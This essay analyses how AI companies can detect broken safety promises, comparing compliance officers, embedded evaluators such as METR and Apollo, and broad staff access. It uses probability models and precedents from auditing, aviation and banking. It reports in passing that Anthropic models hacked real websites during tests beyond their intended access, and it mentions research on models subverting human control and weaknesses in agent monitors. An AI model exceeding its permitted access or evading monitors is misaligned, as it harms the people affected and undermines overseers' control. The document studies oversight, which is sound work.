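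One part of the argument was fairly open. On a combined index of many benchmarks, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. With a range that wide, the rest of the evidence matters a great deal, but outsiders could not see much of it because Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

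METR was able to disclose that fact, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also recorded Anthropic's reason, that the details could help other developers go faster. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is broader than the fixed categories in the October announcement.

Sam McCandlish, who was Anthropic's first RSO and, according to Brinsa, holds the post again, defended the redactions. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. That may well be true, but the officer responsible for Anthropic's safety policy was still defending limits on what the outside witness could show.

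Anthropic's control over publication has at least weakened. It could have vetoed METR's review of the February report. It could also have vetoed a lighter review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. These reviewers had only the internal version of the August report. Anthropic blocked neither review and redacted nothing in either.

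### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to Anthropic's pledge on 12 September by promising that OpenAI would also embed evaluators with employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers; Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings; and Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab.

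Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements did not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI gives each assessor some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and partly trained models, depending on what the assessment needs. METR's first alignment assessment, for example, covers one training run, OpenAI's largest so far to use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR would set its own priorities within that run.

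OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, a claim Mowshowitz thought plausible. The company did not mention Altman's stronger promise. Mowshowitz took the omission as a sign that it was retreating from that promise, but he hoped the pilot would lead to fuller access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers also had doubts and considered the programme far short of what the company had promised.

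Employee-like access makes a large difference in finding broken promises. An evaluator assigned to one training run can study it closely. But if fifteen people elsewhere in the company are using an untested model to sort data, that evaluator has no reason or right to look. An evaluator who can move around the company as employees do might at least hear about it from colleagues over lunch.

Goodfire's role is less like a witness's. Its findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work.

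### Apollo's case for being inside

Apollo Research had argued for much more in September, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), where it objected to the usual practice of testing a finished model shortly before release. By then, a dangerous model may already have worked inside the company for months and could have tampered with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, and testing the model alone can't show, for example, whether the company's monitors cover every place where it uses a model.

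Apollo's example was a 2026 hacking incident involving AI agents, OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face. The problem arose in development, long before the final tests, so those tests could not have caught it. Apollo concluded that outside testers need access equivalent to an employee's.

Apollo Research got narrower access from OpenAI. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside the company under "scoped rules of access". They will examine whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

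Apollo insisted on being able to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, a principle it calls "meta-transparency". OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge.

Mowshowitz quotes a stricter rule for conversations with staff. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells an Apollo evaluator that a required test seems to be missing from the computing logs. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule reasonably keeps rumours out of the final report, but investigations often start with a tip from an employee, and an evaluator without access to the logs could do little to confirm this one.

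### Is METR independent, large and powerful enough?

SE Gyges challenged the arrangement on different grounds in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (September 2026), questioning METR's independence, staffing and authority. The record since then is mixed.

Anthropic's standard is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial part. The operational part is harder to meet because METR needs companies to give it access. METR acknowledges that companies have also given it free use of their models for its evaluations, research and engineering. A company that disliked a review could share less next time.

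So far there is little sign of that. METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and got deeper access in August. That is encouraging, but METR had agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, so the criticism did the company little harm. A review that found Anthropic should delay a model would be a better test.

The staffing numbers are small. Two and a half people for eleven weeks is about half a year's work for one person, at a company that had around 3,000 employees in May. The six embedded staff equal about 0.2% of that workforce, and METR has agreed to work at OpenAI too. But a few skilled people can still find a lot. METR reports that one staff member spent three weeks attacking a subset of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI, with a similar result.

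The weakest point is METR's lack of authority. It can't stop a training run or delay a release, while the RSO can withhold approval. METR published its doubts about the early warning threshold sixteen weeks after the date those doubts applied to. If the models had been dangerous, Anthropic could have been using them throughout that time.

One defence of outside evaluators is that their job shouldn't yet be to judge compliance. Cotra (2026), who worked at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that most safety claims by AI companies are too vague for anyone to verify. Cotra argued that outsiders should instead investigate the important questions and publish as much evidence as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views. Those scientists could then also tell which evaluators are competent, and companies would find it harder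 to get away with hiring friendly ones.

Cotra is right about a claim such as "the risk is low". A promise to run a sabotage test before a model starts unsupervised research is different, because an evaluator can settle whether it was kept by comparing two dates. The redactions are a bigger problem for this defence. The November assessment fell well short of Cotra's standard, and Brinsa quotes METR's own admission that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

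### The evaluator and the internal officer

An internal officer should be able to see more than an outside evaluator. The company can give its own officer the register of compartments, the compute ledger and notice of every new codeword, but it will hesitate to give these to people who also work with its competitors and will eventually leave. METR reduces the risk of leaks by restricting information among its own staff. METR (2026) describes six confidentiality levels. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. This has the usual drawback of compartments, which is that colleagues who might have spotted a mistake can't see the evidence.

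Outside evaluators are more likely than a compliance officer to understand the tests. They do this work full time and can compare methods across companies, while an officer from a compliance background may never have run such a test. The officer knows the company better, including which team usually finishes its paperwork late. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, warned that results are hard to compare when evaluators use inconsistent methods. She added that testing a model without the software around it can misrepresent what it can do.

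An outside evaluator is freer to judge than an internal officer, because Anthropic doesn't set a METR employee's salary or decide their promotion, and the employee's savings needn't rise with Anthropic's share price. A company can put pressure on METR as an organisation by restricting access, but it has less influence over each employee. An internal officer's independence depends entirely on the board's control over the officer's pay and dismissal.

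An officer who finds a problem can report it to the independent directors with every secret detail included, and they might stop the model's use the same week. An outside evaluator can warn the company's managers just as quickly, but its strongest step is publication, which comes later and with passages removed.

Outsiders have more reason to believe the evaluator than a compliance officer whose reports stay inside the company, because the officer has no public record for them to judge. METR, by contrast, has publicly disagreed with Anthropic and disclosed when redactions affected its case.

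A company could use both a compliance officer and outside evaluators. The officer could show the evaluators the register, so they know which compartments exist even if they can enter only a few. The evaluators could then publish whether the officer had been able to open the rest. But under terms like Apollo's, they could not repeat what the officer told them without the company's attestation or their own proof, so the company would have to exempt the officer's statements from that rule.

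## Whether a few witnesses can replace many

A company with a good compliance officer and a team of outside evaluators might conclude that ordinary employees no longer need to see much. Anthropic moved in that direction in July 2026, when it reduced the number of employees guaranteed access to its full Risk Reports to 200 and gave the rest redacted copies, citing sensitive information and the company's growth.

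Anthropic had already published plans in October 2024 for several clearance levels and for tiered compartments around information such as training techniques. But its practice in 2025 was still fairly open. According to Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), technical employees in general could read everything the company had cut from the public version. Anthropic also asked METR and its own Stress-Testing Team whether the cuts were appropriate.

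The July change seems to have attracted little public criticism. One problem is that 200 is a fixed number. Two hundred people would have been about two-thirds of Anthropic's workforce in late 2023, and the share will keep falling if the company keeps growing. Version 3.4 also does not specify who chooses the 200. If Anthropic picks the people who need the report for their work, many of them will have helped to write it.

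Anthropic also relies on these readers as a check. It must get an outside review if a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. The RSO, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can decide that a report meets this description. Under the policy, employees with the full text can also raise concerns if they think a report meets it, which would be much harder for an employee with a redacted copy.

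### The arithmetic of noticing

Suppose n people could notice a breach, and each has the same chance, p, of noticing and reporting it. If they act independently, the chance that none of them reports it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

The numbers below are invented, and only illustrate how the formula behaves.

| Who could report | Chance that each does | Chance of at least one report |
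|---|---|---|
| 200 employees | 2% | 98% |
| The 15 members of a compartment | 2% | 26% |
| 3 officers, acting independently | 50% | 88% |
| 3 officers, whom a single cause silences 40% of the time | 50% the rest of the time | 53% |
| Those 3 officers and the 15 members | As above | 65% |

In the last row, there is a 47.5% chance that none of the officers reports and a 74% chance that none of the fifteen members reports. If the two groups are independent, there is a 35% chance that no one in either group reports.

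On these numbers, three officers are a poor replacement for 200 employees but a large improvement on the fifteen people in the compartment. The comparison depends heavily on each employee's 2% chance of reporting and on whether all 200 could notice the breach. If the 186-page August Risk Report contained a false paragraph about a secret training method, perhaps ten of the 200 readers would know enough to object. If those ten each had a 2% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report would be 18%. If all 200 could notice but each had only a 0.2% chance of reporting, it would be 33%.

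The gap in Anthropic's weapons classifiers suggests that a problem can realistically have very few witnesses. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap lasted from May 2025 until April 2026. If 200 people had each had a 2% chance of noticing and reporting it over those eleven months, the chance that nobody reported it would have been under 2%. For that chance to reach 50%, each person's chance of noticing and reporting it would have to be about 0.35%. A more natural explanation is that hardly anyone knew both that the filters were off for those chats and that they should have been on.

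Employees may also be seeing less of the work done in their name. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study published by the company, found that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026), infers from the August report that people no longer do most of the company's internal code reviews. A code review used to guarantee that a second engineer looked at a colleague's work.

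Wilmers and colleagues also found that employees were building tools to make their agents' work visible. Such tools could make someone more likely to notice a problem, but an employee who builds one to check whether agents finish their tasks won't necessarily learn whether the tasks broke a promise.

### One cause that silences everyone

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several safeguards at once, such as a flood that stops a pump and both its backups. Compliance officers can fail in the same way. If three officers report to the same executive and that executive pressures them, the second and third officers add little protection.

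Suppose a common cause silences every officer with probability c, and otherwise each of n officers reports independently with probability p. The chance of at least one report is then (1 − c) × [1 − (1 − p)^n], which cannot exceed 1 − c however many officers there are. If c is 40% and p is 50%, the chance is 53% with three officers, 56% with four and 60% with ten. Halving c to 20% would raise the chance with three officers to 70%.

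A company that can afford one more witness should therefore look for someone the same executive can't silence. Suppose an outside evaluator is entirely independent of the officers but, because their access is narrower, has only a 20% chance of discovering and reporting the breach. Adding that evaluator to the three officers gives a 62% chance that at least one of them reports it. That is better than adding a fourth officer, even though the officer is more than twice as likely to find the breach.

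The same reasoning applies to the fifteen members of the compartment. They raised the officers' figure from 53% to 65% only because the calculation assumed that whatever silenced the officers would not also silence the members. If the same executive can silence all eighteen people, the combined figure is 54%, barely more than for the officers alone. An executive could quite plausibly have that power in a closed compartment, where everyone may work for the person who approved the breach.

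A common cause can silence a large group too. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide to drafting such laws, cites self-reported data in which equity makes up 44% to 57% of engineers' pay at Anthropic. A disclosure that lowered the company's value would cost nearly all of them money at the same time. If a shared interest like this silenced all 200 readers 40% of the time, their 98% would fall to 59%.

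Silencing 200 people is usually harder than silencing three. An executive can invite three officers to a meeting and persuade them that a test was unnecessary. Persuading 200 people requires something closer to a company-wide announcement, which might itself alert someone.

### What extra readers cost

The formula for leaks has the same form. If each of the n people who know a secret has a chance q of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − q)^n. With q at 0.5%, again an invented number, the chance is 63% for 200 people and 1.5% for three.

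This overstates the advantage of using officers, because a fair comparison starts with the fifteen people who already know the secret. There is a 7% chance that at least one of them will leak it within a year.

| Who knows the secret | Chance of a leak in a year | Chance of a report |
|---|---|---|
| The 15 members | 7% | 26% |
| The 15 members and 3 officers | 9% | 65% |
| 200 employees | 63% | 98% |

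Adding the officers raises the chance of a report by 39 percentage points and the chance of a leak by one to two points. Opening the secret to 200 employees raises the chance of a report by 72 points and the chance of a leak by 56. On these numbers, a company that worries about theft would be right to choose the officers.

However, spies may target the officers more than other employees because each officer can open so many files. If an officer were ten times as likely as an ordinary employee to leak a secret, the figure in the middle row would be 20%, which is a serious risk but still far below 63%.

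The formula also leaves out how much a leak reveals. Suppose a company has thirty compartments of fifteen people each, and each person has a 0.5% chance of leaking in a year. The members would leak 2.25 compartments' secrets a year on average. Three officers who each knew the contents of all thirty compartments would add another 0.45, or 20%. If each officer instead read the files of only seven compartments a year, they would add about 0.1 in the first year, or 5%, and more in later years as they remembered what they had read. Most of the danger officers add therefore comes from the secrets they accumulate.

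For 200 readers of a Risk Report, 63% is probably too pessimistic. The report may mention a method without explaining it, and a rival would then learn from a leak only that the method exists. A company could often write the sensitive paragraph so that readers can judge the risk without learning how to use the method, which would give it much less reason to restrict the report.

### Evidence that lies in several compartments

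The calculations so far assume that anyone who could report a breach could see all of it, but the engineer who noticed a missing sabotage test could see only part. She could see from her scheduling logs that the new model had started work on Monday, but the test records were in the model's own compartment. Someone in that compartment might know that the test was still unfinished on Wednesday, but not that the model was already working.

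Suppose each compartment has fifteen members, and each member has the usual 2% chance of reporting the fragment they see. The chance of at least one report from a given compartment is 26%. If the evidence is split between two compartments, the chance of reports from both is 26% of 26%, or about 7%. If it is split among three and all three fragments are necessary, the chance is under 2%.

Even those figures are optimistic, because the reports have to reach the same person, and that person has to realise that a remark about a model's start date is related to a remark about an unfinished test. The compliance team might instead file them as two minor enquiries.

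An officer with access to both compartments can compare the two dates. The officer still has to decide to look, and may be under pressure not to, but doesn't have to wait for two people who don't know each other to each report half of the problem. Spreading the evidence over more compartments slows the officer down, but it can make the breach almost impossible for ordinary employees to see. This is the strongest argument for a designated witness, and it gets stronger as a company divides its information more finely.

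The advantage disappears when the evidence isn't in any file. Suppose the fifteen agreed over lunch to label an untested model as a tested one, and every record carries the false label. The officer who compares the dates will find them in order. Any of the fifteen could expose the deception in one sentence, but the officer could discover it alone only if the false label conflicted with some record that the fifteen don't control.

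### What exposes fraud, and what has exposed lapses at Anthropic

Data on corporate fraud seem to favour having many potential witnesses over a few. Ganz and Koch report that in other industries, whistleblowers expose 40% of fraud, while internal audits find 16.5%. They take both figures from a 2018 law review article, so the underlying cases are older. On this evidence, a company that relied on its auditors alone would lose its best source of warnings.

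But a company has far more employees than auditors. If it had one internal auditor for every 200 other employees, and all the whistleblowers were employees, each auditor would account for about 80 times as many discoveries as each employee. The 200-to-1 ratio is an assumption, but auditors would still find more per person at a much lower ratio. The fraud figures are therefore consistent with the arithmetic above, in which an officer is much more likely than any single employee to report a breach, but a large enough workforce still detects more in total.

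The percentages also cover only fraud that somebody discovered, so 40% is not the chance that a whistleblower exposes a given fraud. The contributions of auditors and whistleblowers are hard to separate, because an auditor may begin with a rumour from the sales department, and an employee may speak up because an auditor has started asking questions. Audits may prevent frauds that whistleblowers could otherwise have reported, and a count of discoveries leaves out that benefit.

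Fraud can be easier for employees to recognize than a broken safety promise. A bookkeeper who sees a false invoice knows that it is wrong, but an engineer who sees an unfamiliar model sorting training data may not know that the company promised not to use that model for research. Ordinary employees at an AI company will probably be worse at spotting broken promises than the fraud figures suggest, unless the company tells them plainly what it has promised.

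Anthropic's public record supports relying on people who have a duty to look for problems. Anthropic found the four lapses it disclosed in 2024 through its own review, and METR found the inaccurate claim about a staff survey.

In the most striking case, from the summer of 2026, Anthropic's models hacked real websites in three incidents during tests of their hacking ability. The company had not intended to give them internet access. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic didn't notice until trouble at OpenAI prompted a retrospective review, which covered 141,006 test runs. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to a failure of operational security and said it was planning an independent review with METR.

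It is still unclear whether any employee had noticed earlier. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar wrote that one of the questions the company had not fully answered was whether anyone inside or outside it had warned it about the risk of such an incident. If an employee had, the case would support broad visibility and reflect badly on the people who received the warning.

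This public record overrepresents problems found by reviews, because companies or outside reviewers publish the results of reviews, while Anthropic keeps its figures on staff reports private. Employees may have caught ten problems for every one in the public record. The cases show that breaches can persist for a long time in a company full of capable people, and that a deliberate search can find them.

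### Everyone's duty or someone's

Part of the reason may be diffusion of responsibility. A person who sees something wrong feels less obliged to act if many others could act instead. Each of the 200 readers of a Risk Report can reasonably assume that a colleague who knows more about the subject would already have objected.

Game theorists call a simple version of this problem the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose everyone in a group of n people benefits if somebody reports a breach, but the person who reports it loses a tenth of that benefit. Each person would rather someone else reported it. If each person stays silent with probability s, a person is indifferent between reporting and waiting when the chance that all the others stay silent, s^(n−1), equals one-tenth.

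In this model, each person has a 15% chance of reporting in a group of fifteen and a 1.2% chance in a group of 200. The larger group is also slightly less likely to produce at least one report (90%, compared with 92%). A person who knows that nobody else can report will always report, because they gain more from the report than they lose by making it.

Real employees are less calculating than the model assumes. Some will report regardless of what they expect others to do, and a few such people in a group of 200 are enough to make it more likely than the smaller group to produce a report. But the model shows why the same 2% should not be used for both groups. If people rely on one another to report, p falls as n rises, and a company gains less from extra readers than the first formula suggests.

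Assigning a duty to a particular person removes the excuse that somebody else will act. Mowshowitz recalls that Elon Musk said xAI had no safety department because everyone there was responsible for safety. Mowshowitz considers this a bad reason. He thinks a company needs a safety department but must also treat the people who build the models as largely responsible for safety.

Witnesses who have the power to look may not use it unless they also have a duty to. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August Risk Report but, as Mowshowitz notes, did not. The trustees may have had good reasons. If the policy had required them either to request a review or to explain why none was necessary, outsiders would at least know those reasons.

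Duty alone is not enough either, because a conscientious person can only judge what reaches them. In Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents, for example, AI monitors read a large number of transcripts, a second stage filters the alerts, and researchers then read about 50 cases a week. Mowshowitz found that the filter cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two instances it also removed most of the real problems, which the researchers could never see however well they did their job.

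An officer may also risk more by reporting than an ordinary employee does. Ganz and Koch warn that US states do not consistently protect "duty speech", meaning disclosures people make as part of their normal work. An employer could argue that a safety researcher who raised a concern was only doing their job and so isn't a whistleblower. The employer could say the same of every report by a designated witness, because reporting is part of that person's job. In the volunteer's dilemma, even the only person able to report stays silent if they would lose more than they gain by reporting.

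Appointing an officer can make colleagues less watchful, since the fifteen may assume that checking is the officer's job. If each one's chance of reporting fell from 2% to 1%, the combined chance for the officers and the fifteen would drop from 65% to 59%. That would still be far better than having no officers. The loss is greater if employees also stop passing on the small hints that help an officer decide where to look.

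### Officers who get hints

A 50% chance of each officer finding a breach is optimistic if they get no tips. An officer who works alone and reviews seven of thirty compartments a year, chosen at random, has a 23% chance of reviewing the one with the breach. If the officer then finds the breach 80% of the time, the overall chance is 19%.

Suppose that each of the fifteen members has a 5% chance of dropping a hint, such as "you might want to ask when that model was tested". This is higher than the 2% chance of a formal report because a hint takes less courage and certainty. The chance of at least one hint is then 54%. If the officer follows up every hint and otherwise chooses compartments at random, the chance of finding the breach in a year rises from 19% to 52%.

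An employee's hint is so valuable because the officer can investigate it, even if the employee may know only that something felt wrong. The officer can open the test records, compare the dates and go to the board. Without the officer, the same hint might lead nowhere. According to Ganz and Koch, the belief that nobody will act is the main deterrent to potential whistleblowers, so an officer who visibly follows up hints should receive more of them.

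If appointing the officer made the fifteen less watchful, and each one's chance of a hint fell from 5% to 1%, the overall chance would be 27%. The officer would have extensive powers but would spend most of the year in the wrong compartments.

Compliance officers can replace a large group of employees as witnesses for some promises but not for others. They are well suited to a promise to finish a sabotage test before a model starts unsupervised research. The evidence is two dates, when the test ended and when the research began. Other departments keep records that can confirm these dates, and an officer can check every model without waiting for a tip. For this promise, a few officers who answer to different people may well do better than hundreds of employees who each see one date or neither.

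A promise not to use an untested model for research is harder for an officer to check. The breach may look like ordinary work, the records may describe it in harmless terms, and only the people doing it know what they are really doing. An officer can sample only a little of this work. For promises like this, closing more files to employees takes away the hints the officer depends on.

A company can keep many of those hints without spreading its secrets. It could give every compartment a short, plain-language list of the promises that apply to its work, along with the officer's name. The fifteen already know the training method, so they would learn nothing new about it from the list, but they would at least know what counts as a breach.

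A lab could also choose its 200 readers more carefully. If only ten of them understand a disputed passage, the chance that somebody objects is 18%. If the compliance officer, rather than the managers who wrote the report, picked the readers and included forty who understood the passage, the chance would be 55%. The same number of people would be able to leak the report.

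## How witnesses are captured or pressured, and what resists it

The estimate that an officer has a 50% chance of finding and reporting a breach assumes that the officer still wants to report it. Pay, friendship and fear can all change that. An overseer is captured when they come to serve the interests of the people they oversee, and this often happens without a bribe or threat. For example, an officer may stop asking a question because it always annoys the other people in the meeting.

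A company can't learn much about an officer's character in advance, but it decides who appoints the officer, what they earn and who can dismiss them. Other industries have tried changing these arrangements, and in one case researchers measured the effect with a randomised experiment.

### Auditors who wanted the next contract

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported too much pollution could expect the plant to hire someone else next time.

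Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested another arrangement for two years on 473 plants. Plants in the control group kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent teams repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the randomly assigned auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

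Under the old system, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit, whatever the chimney was emitting. They reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, while the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a reading that should have failed. The plants then reduced their pollution, presumably because they expected auditors to report honestly.

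Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they were more truthful under the new one. This suggests that hiring someone with integrity may not be enough to solve the problem. The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements, because the researchers introduced all three together.

Anthropic's outside reviewers are somewhere between the two systems. The company selects them, but the LTBT has to approve the choice, and METR took no payment for its autumn assessment. AI companies could go further by paying into a common fund and letting a body that none of them controls assign the evaluators. But very few organisations can do this work, and a random draw among four evaluators, two of which have conflicts of interest, would barely be random. A common fund would still stop an evaluator's next fee from depending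 on a friendly report.

The officer's assistants could draw lots for compartments, so that no team leader can ask for a sympathetic assistant. Having a colleague repeat some of their checks, chosen at random, would also help. If the assistants complete thirty checks a year and three of the results are false, repeating six gives a 50% chance of including at least one of the false ones, and repeating twelve gives an 80% chance. However, a check on a secret training method is harder to repeat than a pollution reading, because it means giving another person access to the method. Anyone with the right instrument can repeat a pollution reading.

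### Shares and friendships

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, an outside organisation that reviews its Risk Reports can't have a financial interest in the company, and neither can the people who do the review or anyone above them in their organisation. Those people also can't have a family or romantic relationship with, or live with, anyone at Anthropic. The company also wants reviewers who have reasons to be candid, and its example of a bad choice is a team whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies.

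The same document contains no conflict-of-interest rule for the RSO, who approves those Risk Reports together with the chief executive.

The difference in money is large. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) calculates the founders' stakes from the company's stock market filing. Sam McCandlish, whom Brinsa names as the current RSO, had about 232 million shares, worth $13.7 billion at the price investors paid in the last private round. Jared Kaplan, who also held the post, had about 242 million, worth $14.3 billion. If a disclosure lowered the share price by 1%, McCandlish would lose roughly $137 million on paper.

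The filing also lists all seven co-founders as selling stockholders but doesn't yet give the number of shares each will sell. Someone about to sell shares has an extra reason to want bad news to come out later. The founders have promised to give away most of their wealth, which makes greed a less likely motive, but they still have a reason to want a higher share price because it would give them more to donate.

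No employee could fully satisfy the reviewers' rule, since every employee depends on the company for a salary. A company could still pay a designated witness entirely in cash and bar them from holding its shares. That would be expensive, because the witness would be giving up equity, which has lately been the most valuable part of an AI researcher's pay. It would also exclude most current staff unless they sold their shares first.

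Friendship is harder to regulate. Anthropic's rule covers relatives, partners and housemates, but a reviewer could still have sat next to the report's author for five years. An internal witness will almost certainly have friends among the people they check. In the filing, Anthropic lists Daniela Amodei as both president and board chair, and her brother is the chief executive. The board member who receives a complaint about the RSO could therefore be a co-founder who has worked with the RSO since the company began.

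Familiarity with the people they oversee can quickly compromise bank supervisors. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out what its supervisors had missed. In Beim's 2009 report, one staff member recalled seeing capture within three weeks of starting the job. Others described colleagues who had become too deferential to the banks they supervised. An embedded evaluator who eats lunch with an AI lab's researchers every day faces similar pressure without the legal protection that those supervisors had.

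### Ruling on one's own decision

An officer who approves a plan and later receives a complaint about it has to decide whether they made a mistake. Even an honest officer will read the evidence differently because they have already sided with the plan.

A bargaining experiment by Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) measured how knowing one's side in a dispute affects one's judgment of it. Pairs of students read the same papers from a real lawsuit over a motorcycle accident and tried to settle it. Each student also privately predicted what the judge would award, and could win money for accuracy. When students learned their side before reading the papers, the two sides' predictions differed by about $18,600 on average, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned it afterwards, the gap was about $6,900, and 6% failed to settle.

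These students had known their roles for less than an hour. An RSO who has spent months on a release is much more attached to it.

Separating the two jobs is the obvious remedy, and European law already requires something like it for data protection officers. A company that won't separate them can at least have the RSO make the rule before the cases arise, as the experiment did. The RSO could rule in January on what counts as research, in writing and with examples, before any team has a project that depends on the answer. If fifteen people later use an untested model to sort training data, the company can apply the January ruling. The ruling won't cover every case, but a director could see when the RSO had departed from it and ask why.

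An outside review of a disputed decision would also help, but the RSO is again involved, as one of the people who decide whether a Risk Report needs one. The RSO can't block a review alone, but if the RSO opposed one, the directors and trustees would have to disagree with the officer who briefed them.

### Managers who lean on the checker

The closest large-scale precedent for a company employee with a duty to someone outside the company is in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing engineers certify on its behalf that parts of an aircraft meet the safety rules. Boeing pays these authorised representatives, but they are supposed to act for the regulator when they certify something.

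In 2016 Boeing surveyed its employees who were authorized to act for the Federal Aviation Administration. Of those who answered, 39% said they perceived "potential undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it, even though the reporting procedure was meant to protect them. The figures became public through the US House transportation committee, which investigated the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes killed 346 people. "Potential undue pressure" is a loose phrase, and the survey didn't measure how often anyone gave in.

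The committee also described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the aircraft's new flight-control software, MCAS, activated by mistake. The pilot judged that this delay could be catastrophic. Several authorised representatives knew the result, but the committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA. They had the access and the expertise, but nobody had clearly made it their duty to pass on such results.

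In December 2020, Congress made it illegal for a manufacturer's supervisors to interfere with a representative's work for the FAA, and gave the FAA more say over who serves as a representative. Boeing changed its reporting lines so that representatives no longer reported to the managers whose designs they were checking.

The evidence on whether this worked is mixed. In 2021 the FAA questioned 32 of the roughly 1,400 representatives, and about a third described pressure or obstacles to being open with the regulator. An expert panel that reported to the FAA in 2024 thought the new structure reduced opportunities for retaliation but found that some remained, particularly in salary decisions and in the rankings that determine who is furloughed first.

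An AI company would need the same attention to small decisions. Even if the board controls the dismissal of the witness, a research director can still put pressure on the witness's assistants by contributing to their performance reviews. The simplest answer is for one independent director to approve the pay of everyone on the witness's staff, and for nobody in a compartment to have a say in it.

Business goals also put pressure on witnesses. In Mowshowitz's reading of the stock market filing, Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to speed up the building of better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. A witness who reports that a model began unsupervised research without its sabotage test is therefore delaying the work the company considers most urgent.

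### Dismissal

Paul Moore was head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, then one of Britain's largest banks. He told a parliamentary committee in 2009 that he had warned that the bank was growing too fast and that its sales culture was out of balance with its controls. The chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed him in 2004, and HBOS replaced him with a sales executive who had never been a risk manager. Moore sued under Britain's whistleblowing law and settled on terms that required his silence. HBOS nearly collapsed in 2008 and survived only through a takeover and a public bailout.

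HBOS said that Moore had lost his job in a reorganisation, and pointed to an investigation by KPMG, which was also the bank's auditor, that had rejected his claims. HBOS had chosen and paid the firm that judged its conduct, the same arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

Moore might not have saved the bank had he stayed, since he had concentrated on the retail business and corporate lending caused most of the fatal losses. But a parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that the bank's central risk function was weak by design. Moore's successor had also seen what happened to him.

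An official review of bank governance by David Walker had already recommended in 2009 that a bank should need its board's agreement to remove the chief risk officer, and that the chairman or the pay committee's chair should approve the officer's pay. Needing the board's agreement would have forced Crosby to explain himself to the directors, but they could still have agreed with him.

Legal protection failed differently for the US inspectors general. On the night of 24 January 2025, President Trump's White House dismissed about seventeen of them by email, citing changing priorities. The law required the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed, case-specific reason, and Trump had given neither. Eight of them sued. In September 2025 a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but refused to reinstate the eight, because the president could give proper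 notice and dismiss them again a month later.

A notice rule therefore protects only the witness's salary if the AI company can cut off their access on the first day. A witness facing dismissal should keep their access for the full 30-day notice period, finish any open inquiry and meet the independent directors without executives present.

The inspectors general also show that having many witnesses can add little protection against a common-cause failure. They worked in separate agencies, with separate staffs and budgets, but a single superior removed them all in one evening.

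KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed a plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said it fired the executive for sex discrimination against a colleague, an allegation the executive called "absolutely false". Outsiders cannot tell which account is true. If independent directors had to approve such a dismissal, as they do for an investment fund's compliance officer, they would at least see the evidence first.

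### The compliance chief who joined in

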